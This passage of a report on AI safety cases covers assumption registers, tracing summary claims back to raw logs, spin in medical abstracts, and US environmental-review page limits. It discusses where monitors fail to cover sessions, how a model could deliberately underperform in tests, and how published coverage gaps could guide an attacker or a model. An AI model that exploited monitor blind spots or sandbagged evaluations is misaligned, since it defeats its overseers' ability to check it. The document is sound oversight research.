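Suppose the developer's top claim, that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, rests on two smaller ones:

- Claim A: the model, working alone, can enter at most 2 per cent of well-defended company networks.
- Claim B: the developer will notice at least 90 of every 100 attempts by customers to use the model against a company network.

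The register below has three invented entries. "Sensitivity" is how far a claim changes if the assumption is somewhat wrong.

| Field | Full ability | Same set-up | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Within 12 months, nobody will get more out of version 2.1 than our testers did | Customers use version 2.1 with the tools, memory and time limits that we tested | The monitor flags at least 90 of every 100 attempts to attack a network |
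| Claims that depend on it | A and the top claim | A and the top claim | B and the top claim |
| Basis | 200 hours of work on the prompts, with no improvement in the last 50 | Engineers compared the release settings with the test settings on 2 March | The monitor flagged 190 of 200 attacks that our staff staged, all in sessions it could read |
| Sensitivity | No margin: if better prompts doubled the model's success rate, our test would support a limit of only 4 per cent | Unknown for memory that lasts between sessions, which we did not test | If the monitor can read only 80 per cent of sessions, it flags about 76 attempts in 100 |
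| Owner | Head of cyber testing | Head of product release | Head of security operations |
| Sign of failure | Anyone enters a test network with new prompts or tools | A daily comparison of settings finds a difference | A victim reports an attack that the monitor did not flag |
| Review date | 1 June, then every three months | Before each product update | The first day of each month |
| Action if false | Withdraw Claim A, limit network tools to vetted customers and retest | Switch off the new feature until we have tested it | Block sessions that the monitor cannot read, and search stored logs for missed attacks |

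Filling in the sensitivity field can show the developer that it needs more evidence. A clean result on 149 networks supports a limit of 2 per cent and no lower, so any improvement in prompting breaks Claim A. A clean result on 299 networks would support a limit of 1 per cent (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05), so Claim A would still hold if the success rate doubled.

"Unknown" is an acceptable entry, and it helps reviewers decide what to test. Differences in set-up can have large effects. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored very differently in two harnesses.

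In the third entry, the staged attacks measure how well the monitor judges what it reads, but not how much it reads. With full coverage the monitor misses 5 attempts in 100, and with 80 per cent coverage it misses 24. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) raises the same issue about a real company, discussing an incident in which Anthropic could not confirm part of its account because it had no monitoring record. Anthropic's offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, and the post calls the assumptions about coverage load-bearing.

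Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost should be unambiguous and not the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead. With AI, both people and the model could make such an attempt. A model that deliberately does badly in tests would also keep the first entry's sign of failure from appearing, so the developer should choose at least one sign that the model cannot easily suppress, such as reports from victims.

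### What a register is worth to a reviewer

Suppose a case has 500 assumptions, one of which is false, and the register lists 25. A review team tests 20 of the 25, chosen at random. If the chance that the register includes the false assumption is p, the chance that the team tests it is 20/25 × p, or 0.8p. If the team instead chose 20 at random from all 500, the chance would be 4 per cent, as found earlier.

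| Chance that the false assumption is in the register (p) | Chance that the team tests it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 0% | 0% |

The register beats random testing whenever p is above 5 per cent. That is a low bar, because authors who chose their 25 entries at random would reach it. They fall below it only if they tend to leave out the false assumption in particular, through a shared blind spot or on purpose.

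Competent reviewers don't pick assumptions at random, so their results are harder to improve on. In the earlier example, a quick screening of all 500 assumptions gave a chance of up to 28 per cent, and p has to be above 35 per cent to exceed that.

Lengthening a register can make a false assumption less likely to be tested. If p is the chance that the register includes the false assumption, a team that can test 20 of n entries has a 20p/n chance of testing it. A cautious developer that lists 200 assumptions might raise p to 90 per cent, but the team's chance of testing the false one would drop to 9 per cent. Every entry in such a register may be defensible, but the trivial ones make the important ones hard to find. Dewar and colleagues set no firm maximum but write that "2,000 is clearly too many". They also warn planners against trimming the list too early, and want senior leaders to agree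 to any cut, since deleting an assumption means deciding to stop watching a risk.

### Finding the assumptions that the authors left out

Authors leave out some assumptions because they haven't noticed making them, and others because writing them down would be awkward. Dewar and colleagues call the awkward ones suppressed, and give the example of the Army's assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. An AI company's equivalent might be that managers will stop a profitable product when the monitor raises an alarm. Dewar also describes organisations that carry out a plan successfully, forget what they assumed and absorb the assumptions into standard procedure, where nobody questions them.

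An independent search can recover some of these. Dewar and colleagues suggest identifying the choices in a plan and asking what would have to be true for each to be right. The developer in the example chose to test the model on company networks, which makes sense only if any catastrophic attack would have to get through such a network. That assumption does not appear in any of the three entries above.

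Views differ on whether the searchers should see the developer's register first. Dewar would show it to them with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites people to add any obvious one that is missing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ideally decide which parts of a case are weakest before they read the developer's answer, so that it doesn't bias them. A team can do both by searching before it sees the register, then comparing the register with its own list and searching again.

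Searching blind also gives an estimate of p. Suppose the developer lists 25 assumptions that the case depends on, and outsiders list 20 without seeing the developer's list. If ten appear on both lists, the developer found half of what the outsiders found, so p is about 50 per cent. If the searches were independent, there are about 50 such assumptions in all (25 × 20 ÷ 10), and about 15 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

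Combining the lists raises p to about 70 per cent but lengthens the register to 35 entries. With 20 tests, the chance of testing the false assumption is 40 per cent, the same as before the search. The team gains only if it uses the extra information to choose which entries to test. If it can safely rule out ten entries with strong evidence behind them, the chance rises to 56 per cent. The ten assumptions that only the outsiders found are a sensible place to start testing, because the developer has probably never checked them.

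### What ONR expects

ONR expects a nuclear safety case to identify its key assumptions, the basis for them and how sensitive the case is to them. The scope should state any limits to the case's validity, including time periods and assumptions. If an assumption applies to a later stage of the project, the company should record it in the case where it first arises. Before a plant starts operating, the company confirms that its safety assumptions are still valid.

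In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which the June 2026 version replaced, ONR already asked companies to identify key assumptions to carry forward from one stage to the next. In nuclear projects, companies may need to carry an assumption forward for decades, because designers make assumptions about decommissioning long before anyone dismantles the plant.

ONR does not ask for a separate register, but for complex projects it suggests a strategy document that can cover how the company manages assumptions and uncertainties, and it leaves the format to the company. Its guidance covers the statement, basis and sensitivity fields well. It covers ownership less closely, because it assigns responsibility for the safety case as a whole, but it does require whoever is responsible to understand the assumptions. It does not ask for a sign of failure or a planned response for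 each assumption. The guidance also describes what ONR wants to see, and companies may do something different. The Army's list of 23 assumptions is a worked defence example, but it supported a plan for future warfare, not a safety case.

### Assumptions in AI risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports contain many assumptions, but the company organizes the reports by risk and claim. METR (2026) describes the report on Claude Opus 4.6 as covering eight pathways to harm and four general claims, and the LessWrong post describes a similar structure in the August report. Neither account mentions a list of assumptions with an owner for each and the signs that would show it had failed.

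One argument in the August report shows what such a list could add. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, that many of them would happen where the company monitors, that it would detect at least one, and that it would then prevent the harm. Each of these four assumptions would make a good register entry. If each had a 90 per cent probability of being true, given the ones before it, the probability that all four were true would be only about 66 per cent (0.9^4). A reader who finds each assumption plausible could easily overestimate how likely the conclusion is.

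The closest thing to a register was the checklist that METR used as a reviewer of the 2025 pilot report, which led Anthropic to correct its account of its training. METR had used a similar checklist in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR published the questions it asked Anthropic but could not publish the answers. It also wanted the report to spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if the evidence turned out to be wrong. With a register, the developer would have done much of this work before the review began.

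Writing an assumption down also makes it easier to challenge. DeepMind included its premise about human oversight in its diagram, and the outside reviewers immediately focused on it.

### Entries without owners and assumptions that expire

A register does little good if nobody has to act on it. Hazard H73 was in the Nimrod's hazard log, but it passed from one organisation to another without anyone dealing with it properly. Each entry needs a named owner with the authority to carry out the action in the last field. For example, if that action is to restrict a product, the owner should not be a head of testing who lacks the power to do so.

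Owners also change jobs. When responsibility for a safety case moves, ONR expects a formal handover in which the new holder accepts it. The same rule would suit individual entries in the register. An owner may also have reasons to overlook a failed assumption. In the example, the head of product release has to report a difference in settings that will delay the release. An automatic daily comparison removes some of the owner's discretion over what to report, provided that someone outside the product team also receives the result.

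Assumptions about AI models can quickly become false, partly because developers try to build the capabilities that a safety case assumes are missing. The reviewers of DeepMind's case noted that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful as a product. A company that assumes its current model lacks them is therefore likely to be training its next model to have them. The reviewers recommended that the case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid, which is the same information that the sign-of-failure field records.

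Some assumptions may be out of date by the day a safety case is published. Anthropic (2025) stopped gathering evidence for its pilot report on 20 August and finalised it on 26 October, nearly ten weeks later. The August 2026 report covers the company's models up to 15 July, and Claude Opus 5 came out nine days later. ONR normally accepts up to ten years between full reviews of a nuclear safety case, which would be far too long for an AI safety case.

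A review date alone is not enough, because an assumption can fail before that date. Anthropic had argued that severe misalignment was unlikely in models that nobody had deliberately trained to be misaligned. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic became less confident of this after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. It adjusted the argument in its next report. If a register had listed this kind of incident as a sign of failure, the owner would have known in July to reconsider the assumption and every claim that depended on it.

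### A map for attackers

A good register is also a list of the best places to attack. Anyone who reads that the monitor does not cover a fifth of sessions knows to look for those sessions, and a model might use the same information if it finds the document in its training data or on a company server.

The developer can still publish part of the entry. In the example, it could publish the statements, the claims that depend on them, the owners' job titles and the review dates, but withhold the coverage figure and the exact sign of failure. A trusted reviewer would see the full version. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers who withhold evidence say that it exists and explain its role in the argument.

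Anthropic already does some of this with its risk reports. It marked each redaction in place in the pilot report, and METR, which had read the original, judged the redactions justified on balance. The contents list of a report Anthropic published in early 2026 shows one appendix only as redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that METR had seen five passages missing from the public version. A developer could use the same arrangement to hide an embarrassing assumption by claiming that it was withheld for security. The outside reviewer should therefore check the number of withheld entries as well as their contents, and say publicly whether any of them would change the conclusion.

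## Writing a summary report that leads back to the evidence

An assumption register helps a reviewer choose what to test, but the people deciding may read only the summary report, the document at the top of a submission. In British defence, it is also the only part that anyone formally approves. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's online guidance on managing safety, says that the body of evidence "cannot itself be approved, accepted, endorsed and authorised". Officials sign the summary report instead, so they may never learn about a result its author left out.

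### The report at the top

ONR calls this document the overall safety report. It sets out the claims and the main arguments for them. It usually also describes the plant and summarises the main hazards, the measures against them, the remaining risk and whether the company complies with the law. More detailed reports sit beneath it, for example on how the company designed, built and operates the plant. The bottom level consists of records such as experimental data, calculations and training records.

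ONR expects the overall safety report to make sense on its own and to link clearly to all the documents that support it. Authors trying to make the report self-contained can copy in too much from those documents, and ONR lists excessive detail in the top document as a symptom of a poor case. Clear links let authors leave detail out because readers can find it in the supporting documents.

The nuclear industry has its own guide, *Right First Time Safety Cases: How to write a usable safety case*. The Safety Case Forum, which brings together specialists from Britain's nuclear operators, reissued it in March 2020. The Forum's guidance is advisory, though it hopes all its member companies will adopt it over time. More than five years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Review still called for a reset, which suggests that advice alone was not enough.

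The defence equivalent is the safety case report, which summarises the arguments and evidence and records progress on safety work. ASEMS describes it as a snapshot that gives limited assurance at the time of publication. Its length depends on the reader, because the person who approves the report needs a concise summary, while a regulator needs more technical detail and references to the supporting documents.

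Summaries are necessary because the evidence for a complex system can be vast. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* warns that many aircraft safety cases are simply repositories that do not connect the evidence to the claims, and that readers of a long text can get lost in cross-references.

Applications for new medicines have a similar structure. The Common Technical Document, the international format for these applications, gives length guidance for the overviews at the top, while the study reports beneath them can be as long as necessary. A company can add a study report without giving everyone more to read. But whoever writes a short overview has to choose which results to mention, so reviewers need a way to check that choice.

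### Following a claim down and a result up

In the earlier example, the developer claims that it will notice at least 90 of every 100 attempts by customers to use its language model against a company network. A reviewer can follow that claim from the summary report to the raw test log:

1. The summary report states the claim and refers to section 6 of the monitoring argument.
2. Section 6 gives the reasoning, which is that the monitor flagged 95 per cent of the attacks staged by the developer's staff, and refers to a test report.
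3. The test report gives the result as 190 of 200 attacks and lists the log entry for each one.
4. The log shows what happened in each session. The reviewer checks the 200 entries and counts 190 alerts.

Every link works and every number is right. The reviewer then starts again from the log, which has 250 entries:

1. Entry 214 records a staged attack in a session that the monitor could not read. There was no alert. Another 49 entries are the same.
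2. The test report does not list these 50 entries. A note on method says that the testers excluded "invalid sessions".
3. Section 6 and the summary report do not mention any exclusions.

With the 50 sessions included, the monitor flagged 190 of 250 attacks, or 76 per cent, and the claim fails. The developer had no good reason to exclude these sessions, because a customer's attack could also take place in a session that the monitor cannot read.

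The first route could not reveal the problem because it led only to evidence that the author had chosen to cite. The log also contains the results that nobody cited. Under ASEMS, safety requirements should be traceable "to and from their source", and the same two-way link would be useful for test results.

A result needs no sentence of its own in the summary report if it counts towards a figure there or if the developer excluded it under a rule set before the test. The log must also be complete. Numbering entries as the test runs makes deletions easier to spot, and comparing the log with the runs listed in a pre-registration can reveal whole tests that are missing.

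If the reviewer picked ten of the 250 entries at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 50 unreadable sessions would be about 90 per cent. If the testers had excluded only two sessions, the chance would be 8 per cent. Starting with unfavourable entries works better. In this log, 60 sessions have no alert, and ten picked from those would include about eight unreadable ones on average.

### Scoring ten claims

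A reviewer can also measure how well the links in a summary report work. The reviewer picks ten of its numbered claims at random and tries to trace each one to a particular record, calculation or set of results, counting each reference followed as one step. The reviewer gives up on a claim after 30 minutes and records the last reference followed.

The scores below are invented.

| Claim | Reached specific evidence? | Steps | Minutes | Where the trail ended |
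|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model entered none of 149 simulated networks | Yes | 3 | 6 | Log of 1,490 attempts |
| The networks match the specification in Appendix C | Yes | 2 | 4 | Build records |
| Professional testers found our networks no harder than their clients' | No | 4 | 14 | Report on an older set of networks |
| Engineers spent 200 hours improving the prompts | Yes | 3 | 9 | Timesheets |
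| The monitor flags at least 90 of every 100 attacks | Yes | 3 | 8 | Log of staged attacks |
| The release settings match the test settings | Yes | 2 | 5 | Comparison dated 2 March |
| Staff answer every alert within an hour | No | 2 | 12 | Policy saying that they should |
| Staff can switch off the network tools in ten minutes | Yes | 5 | 22 | Record of a drill |
| An outside team confirmed the main results | No | 1 | 30 | A 240-page report, cited without a page number |
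| The model refuses requests to write malicious code | Yes | 3 | 7 | Scored answers |

Seven of the ten claims led back to specific evidence, in a median of three steps and seven minutes. The other three need different fixes. The developer can fix the claim about the outside team in a minute by adding a page number, but it may have to run a new test to support the claim about professional testers. The claim about alerts cites a policy, which describes what staff are supposed to do but doesn't show that they do it.

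The exercise took just under two hours, about an eighth of the time the review team in the earlier example needed to test one claim, so it makes sense to do it first and return the submission if the links are poor. But ten claims are too few for a precise estimate. Even if all ten had led back to evidence, about a quarter of the claims in the summary report could still be untraceable, since a sample of ten would then include no untraceable claims about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

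The claim about the monitor passed, although the developer had left out 50 sessions. A good score shows that a reviewer can find the evidence, but not that the evidence is complete or supports the claim. The reviewer should therefore also trace ten unfavourable results upwards and report the two scores separately. The reviewer should choose the ten claims after receiving the submission, because a developer that knew them in advance could fix only the links for those claims.

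### Spin in medical abstracts

The abstract of a medical paper is a very short summary report, and researchers have counted how often abstracts contain spin, meaning wording or emphasis that could mislead readers. Like "strategic drafting", the term does not assume a motive. *“Spin” in wound care research* quotes Boutron and colleagues, who wrote that spin can come from ignorance, unconscious bias or "wilful intent to deceive".

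Boutron and colleagues examined 72 trials with no statistically significant effect on their main outcome. They found spin in 49 of the abstracts (68 per cent) and 44 of the main texts (61 per cent). *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found spin in 40 of 51 abstracts of such trials (78 per cent).

Some spin stops short of claiming that the treatment worked. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* covers 78 acupuncture trials without a significant main result. The conclusions of 44 abstracts contained spin, and 23 of those claimed a benefit without taking the main result into account. In *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, 25 of 71 trials had spin. The most common kind, found in 20 trials, was optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging". Only three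 selectively left out an outcome, though omissions are harder to detect in a published paper.

Comparing a summary with the main text would miss much of this. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in more of the main texts (62 of 93) than the abstracts (53 of 93). In *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials*, the abstract had a stronger conclusion than the main text in 11 of 87 papers, but in 34 the conclusion did not reflect the reported estimate. A reviewer therefore has to compare the summary with the results themselves, because the main text may have the same slant.

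Pre-registration does not solve the problem either. Of the 27 acupuncture trials registered in advance, 13 had spin in the abstract's conclusion, compared with 17 of the 26 unregistered ones. With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance. A registered plan shows which result was supposed to matter most, but the author still decides how to describe it.

These counts rely on researchers' judgements about wording, and they do not measure how far spin changes a reader's decision.

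### Who should write the summary report

Neither ONR nor the Ministry of Defence specifies who must write the report. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* leaves such arrangements to the company. The ministry, a contractor or a third party may write a defence safety case report, but ASEMS tells contractors not to produce a safety case in isolation from the people who will use the system.

An outside author would have less reason to soften bad results but would know less about the tests, and the developer could more easily disown claims it hadn't written. It is therefore better for the developer to write the summary report and for others to check specific parts.

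ASEMS defines "agreeing" a document as confirming that it fairly represents the current situation, as far as the signatory knows. The person who ran each test could agree, in this sense, the summary report's sentences about that test. In the example, the person who ran the monitoring test would have to sign a sentence that left out 50 sessions. Signatories should also record what they read, since QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod work without opening the reports.

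The summary report should also include the reviewer's own words. ASEMS's template includes a formal report from the independent safety auditor, if there is one. The project's safety committee then adds its observations before the summary report goes to the person who authorises it. An AI developer could give its outside reviewer a page of the summary that the company cannot edit.

ONR advises companies to finish the overview of a periodic safety review after the individual reviews that inform it. An author who drafts the conclusion before the results arrive may be reluctant to change it.

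### Whether the worst findings must appear

ASEMS's template requires authors to report more problems than ONR's description of the overall safety report does. They must include any counter-evidence that may invalidate the case, any safety requirements that the system is unlikely to meet, and any unfinished actions, with the organisation responsible for each. ASEMS also accepts that a safety case may conclude that the system is not safe enough. ONR expects the safety case to identify its weaknesses, but does not list them among the usual contents of the overall safety report.

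Even in the defence template, the counter-evidence comes after the executive summary. The summary is meant to confirm that the work is going satisfactorily and that everyone has acknowledged their responsibilities, and to recommend whether to proceed. A senior official who reads only the summary could approve a system without seeing the counter-evidence.

A stricter version of the earlier rule about naming the worst result would require that result directly after each main claim, on the first page where the claim appears, so the developer could not satisfy the rule by moving the result to an appendix. For the monitor, the text might read: "The monitor flagged 190 of 250 staged attacks. It could not read 50 of the sessions and raised no alert in any of them."

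A single bad result can also mislead. If a developer runs 100 tests, a few will probably go badly by chance. The summary report should give the number of tests the result came from and let the developer explain why the result still supports the claim. The developer also chooses which result counts as the worst, so the reviewer should independently pick the worst result from the logs.

### Linking to evidence that must stay confidential

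Some evidence has to stay secret, such as the prompts for a test of dangerous abilities. The Ministry of Defence separates records by classification to deal with a similar problem. Under ASEMS, unclassified safety documents should be easy to retrieve and open to inspection by other government departments, safety regulators and authorised public representatives.

A reference is of little use to a reviewer who cannot open the document in the time available, which can happen even when the document isn't secret. According to ONR's appendix on the Nimrod, people could fully access the aircraft's safety case from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

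If the public cannot see a document, the summary report can still link to an entry that describes it. The entry would give a permanent reference number, the type of evidence, its date and hash, the claims that depend on it, the reason for withholding it, and who holds it. In the example, the public could learn that the monitoring log has 250 entries and that the monitor flagged 190 attacks, without learning which kinds of session it could not read. The same kind of entry would work where the law requires a developer to publish a summary of an otherwise confidential report.

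A reviewer with full access could then trace the ten claims and publish the scores, including how many claims led to withheld documents. The reviewer should check that each document matches its hash, because the developer could otherwise supply a different version.

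## Setting page limits, and what US environmental reviews show about them

A summary report can grow so long that nobody finishes reading it, and a page limit is the obvious remedy. The United States has had one since 1978 for environmental impact statements, the detailed reviews that federal agencies must write before doing anything likely to affect the environment significantly, such as licensing a mine or funding a highway. The limit has stayed at 150 pages, or 300 for complex proposals, but its legal force, the definition of a page and the material that counts towards the total have changed.

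### From advice to law

The limit began as a rule under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, wrote in 1978 that the text "shall normally be less than 150 pages". The word "normally" left agencies free to write more.

In 2017 the Department of the Interior told its bureaus, in Secretarial Order 3355, to keep to the same page limits. In 2020 CEQ dropped the word "normally" from the limits for every agency and required a senior official to approve in writing any statement over 300 pages. It also limited environmental assessments, the shorter reviews that agencies write when they expect no significant effect or do not yet know, to 75 pages. Congress put all three limits into the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023.

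The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) no longer makes binding rules. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) reports that CEQ withdrew all its NEPA regulations on 11 April 2025, after a series of court decisions and an executive order. Agencies now write their own procedures. *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, by CEQ's chairman (Scarlett, 2025), gives them guidance, and CEQ's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* offers model wording that they are free to ignore. Agencies have followed the template on page limits, and Beveridge & Diamond's *Agency NEPA Guidance Comparison* (2025) found the same numbers in the procedures of the Interior, Transportation and Energy departments and the Army Corps of Engineers.

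The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) moved most of the department's procedures into a handbook, which the department can change without public consultation. The law firm Perkins Coie says the handbook keeps the page limits. In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a rule with the same limits, according to ArentFox Schiff's *What You Should Know About EPA's Recent Actions to Narrow Scope*.

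| Version | Left out of the count | Definition of a page | Official's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 rule | Everything outside four core parts, including the summary, public comments and appendices | None | None |
| 2017 Interior order | Appendices | None | Senior approval to exceed the limit |
| 2020 rule | Appendices, maps, graphs and tables | 500 words | Written approval to exceed 300 pages |
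| 2023 statute | Citations and appendices | None | None |
| 2024 rule (withdrawn) | Citations, appendices, maps, graphs and tables | 500 words | None |
| 2025 template | Citations and appendices | Letter paper, one-inch margins, 12-point type, single spacing | Certifies that the agency put the most important matters first |

Each definition of a page has a loophole. Under the 2024 rule, as the Council on Environmental Quality's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)* explains, 150 pages meant 75,000 words plus any number of tables and maps, so an author could make room by turning paragraphs into tables. Under the 2025 template, pages of tables and maps count, but the rules on type size do not apply to them, and a sheet larger than letter paper counts as one page. An agency could therefore print a long table in tiny type on one large sheet and count it as a single page.

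CEQ has also reversed its advice on appendices. In 2024 it suggested that agencies put technical analyses there. The 2025 template allows data, scientific tables and statistical calculations in an appendix but forbids "additional substantive analysis", because that would get round the page limit. This distinction can be hard to apply, since a calculation of how far a pollutant spreads through groundwater could count as either.

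Under the template, the certifying official states that the agency considered everything the law requires and that, in its judgement, whatever it shortened or left out was less important to the decision. This makes a named official responsible for the omissions, but the certificate does not have to list them, so a reader cannot tell whether the official was right. Federal highway rules require less. According to Caltrans, California's transport department, the lead agency's signature on the document is enough to certify that it complies.

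### How long statements were under the advisory limit

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) covers 656 final statements, with a median length of 447 pages. About 7 per cent had 150 pages or fewer, and 27 per cent had 300 or fewer. The main documents averaged 661 pages and their appendices another 1,042, for an average total of about 1,700. A few very long statements pull these averages up. The median appendix had 423 pages, while four statements on a national communications network for emergency services averaged 5,654 pages before appendices.

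The 7 per cent figure may be too high. An agency that needs to make only small changes to its draft can publish a list of corrections instead of a new version, and CEQ counted the list as if it were the whole statement. It found 20 such lists between 2010 and 2017, averaging 152 pages. The 7 per cent represents only about 46 of the 656 statements, so a noticeable share of those 46 may be corrections to much longer documents.

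CEQ then recounted the 2018 statements without the material that the limit had never covered, such as cover sheets, summaries, contents pages and lists of recipients. This is the fairer test of whether agencies followed the rule. On this count, 19 per cent of the statements had 150 pages or fewer and 51 per cent had 300 or fewer, so about half still exceeded the higher figure. The statements had not become shorter. Their text averaged 489 pages and the excluded material 178, and the total of 667 is almost the same as the average for all six years.

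### What happened after the 2023 statute

*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), written for the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, compares reviews of energy projects from before and after the limits became law. It counts every 500 words of body text as a page. The mean length of an impact statement fell by 15 per cent, from 317 to 269 pages, and the median fell by 18 per cent, from 260 to 212.

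Compliance remained uneven. Of the later statements, 32 per cent had 150 pages or fewer, 33 per cent had between 150 and 300, and 35 per cent still had more than 300. Of the environmental assessments, which are shorter documents, 83 per cent kept within 75 pages, but their length had hardly changed, so little of that compliance can be attributed to the law.

Congress reserved the 300-page limit for proposals of "extraordinary complexity", but about as many statements relied on that limit as stayed within 150 pages. The analysis does not show how many agencies had declared their proposals extraordinarily complex. If few had, the true compliance rate is closer to 32 per cent than to 65 per cent.

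Zapatka and Landau did not measure appendices or the quality of the reviews. The 48 pages that agencies cut may have been padding, important material or text they moved into an appendix, and the figures would look the same in all three cases. The analysis also cannot isolate the effect of the page limits, because the same law set deadlines, which may have led agencies to write less. Many of the later statements were probably under way before June 2023, which would hide some of the effect. Statements that agencies both started and finished since then were completed quickly, and may concern simpler projects.

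| Statements | What counts as a page | 150 or fewer | 300 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, 2013–2018 | A page of the main document | 7% | 27% |
| All agencies, 2018 | A page of the core text | 19% | 51% |
| Energy projects, after June 2023 | 500 words of body text | 32% | 65% |

The sample and the definition of a page both change from row to row, so the apparent steady improvement may not be real. People also repeat such figures without their dates. For example, ArentFox Schiff wrote in 2026 that statements "currently average 661 pages", which is the figure for 2013 to 2018.

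### Why agencies write so much

The Council on Environmental Quality lists causes of length but does not measure them. Some projects are complicated. When several agencies share a statement, each needs enough detail for its own decision. Some agencies combine the statement with other legally required documents, such as a fishery management plan. Public comments and the replies to them account for most of the growth between the draft and final versions. That growth averaged 86 pages and exceeded 1,000 pages in 18 cases.

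Fear of litigation is probably the strongest cause, because it gives agencies a reason to add material they do not need to make their decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that opponents challenge a higher percentage of full impact statements in court than of other environmental reviews.

Suppose an official is deciding whether to add ten pages about an unlikely effect of a new road. In this invented example, writing the pages costs $20,000, and leaving them out creates a 1 per cent chance that a judge will send the project back, at a cost of $10 million. The omission has an expected cost of $100,000, so the official adds the pages. With 50 such effects, the statement grows by 500 pages, even though each addition was sensible. Under a page limit, the official still has the same reason to write the ten pages, but now has a reason to put them in an appendix, where they still protect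 the project in court.

If judges treated omissions more leniently, so that the chance of losing fell to 0.1 per cent, the omission would cost only $10,000 on average, and the official would leave the pages out.

The Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* may have this effect. The case concerned a planned 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah. The federal impact statement had more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court overturned the approval, partly because the agency had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Judges now ask only whether the agency reasonably analysed the project in front of it. Martin and Perls (2025) explain in *Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures* that judges must also give "substantial deference" to an agency's choice of which effects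 to include. Even a real gap in a statement is no longer automatically a reason to cancel the approval.

Agencies can still lose in court. The Supreme Court accepted that some effects count even if they occur later or outside the project's area. Martin and Perls, of Harvard's environmental law programme, think CEQ's draft template went further than the decision by telling agencies generally to leave out remote effects. An agency that omits everything the template allows could therefore omit too much. Commenters on the Department of the Interior's new procedures warned that thin records would have to be repaired later in court, but the department dismissed this harm as speculative. The data on energy projects run only to 2025, so they cannot yet show whether agencies are writing less because they fear the courts less.

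### The case for long documents

An outsider can find an author's mistake only in material the author hands over. Under a page limit, the author decides what to drop, and is less likely than an outsider to notice that a dull-looking table contradicts the conclusion. In the earlier example of the monitoring test, the reviewer found the 50 excluded sessions by reading a log that was too long for any summary. A strict limit on the whole submission would have given the developer a respectable reason to withhold that log.

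Public comment on environmental reviews works in the same way. Every earlier set of CEQ rules required agencies to publish a draft statement, invite comments and reply to them in the final version. According to Martin and Perls, this helped agencies find and correct errors before approving a project. The comments and replies also make documents longer, so some of the length that critics complain about is the record of people challenging the agency. The 2025 template makes publishing a draft optional. If statements become shorter and worse over the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether the page limits or the loss of public comment made them worse.

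Long documents also suit the way specialists read. A hydrologist checking the groundwater chapter needs all of it and can ignore the rest, so 1,000 well-indexed pages may serve her better than 300 that summarise every subject.

A thorough document can save work later, too. Some agencies write one broad review of a programme, then rely on it in shorter reviews of individual sites. For low-carbon energy projects, Zapatka and Landau found that statements relying on a broad review took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for standard ones. The samples were small, and the figures exclude the time spent on the broad review. AI developers could similarly reuse a thorough analysis of their monitoring across several models, provided someone had tested it.

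These are good reasons to hand over a lot of evidence, but the argument itself can still be short. A reader who has the complete log loses nothing if the developer explains in two pages why the log supports its claim. Limiting only the length of the explanation therefore avoids most of the harm that defenders of long documents fear.

### How far the lesson carries over to AI

A page limit that forces evidence out is more dangerous for a safety case than for an environmental impact statement. NEPA requires an agency's decision to be informed, even if it is unwise. An agency may report that a dam will destroy a valley and build it anyway. A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough, so leaving out one bad result can reverse the conclusion.

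Federal agencies also face more outside scrutiny than frontier AI developers do. An agency must produce the statement, although since 2023 the company behind a project may draft it under the agency's supervision. Judges, other agencies and the public can read it, and opponents can sue if it is inadequate. A frontier AI developer writes its safety case mainly for its own managers and can often meet a page limit by disclosing less, so a page limit for safety cases has to come with a list of required contents.

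Fear of opponents in court probably explains much less of the length of an AI company's documents than of an environmental review, so a ruling like *Seven County* would not shorten them much. The 15 to 18 per cent fall in energy statements also doesn't show what a limit would achieve for AI. The experience with definitions is more useful, because an author on any subject who finds a limit inconvenient can move text into tables, appendices or separate reports.

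The exception for complexity would work poorly for safety cases, because every frontier developer could claim that its model is extraordinarily complex, and would often be right. If a rule allows longer documents in special cases, the reviewer should decide whether to grant the extra pages, because the reviewer has to read them.

### Four ways to set a limit

| Design | Main advantage | How a developer could get round it | Possible repair |
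|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit on the whole submission | Anyone can check it | Leave out evidence | Fix the required evidence by rule |
| Word limit on the main argument | Evidence stays available | Continue the argument in an appendix | Give no weight to reasoning that appears only there |
| Limit on the number of claims | The developer has to choose what matters | Join several claims with "and" | Allow one proposition per claim |
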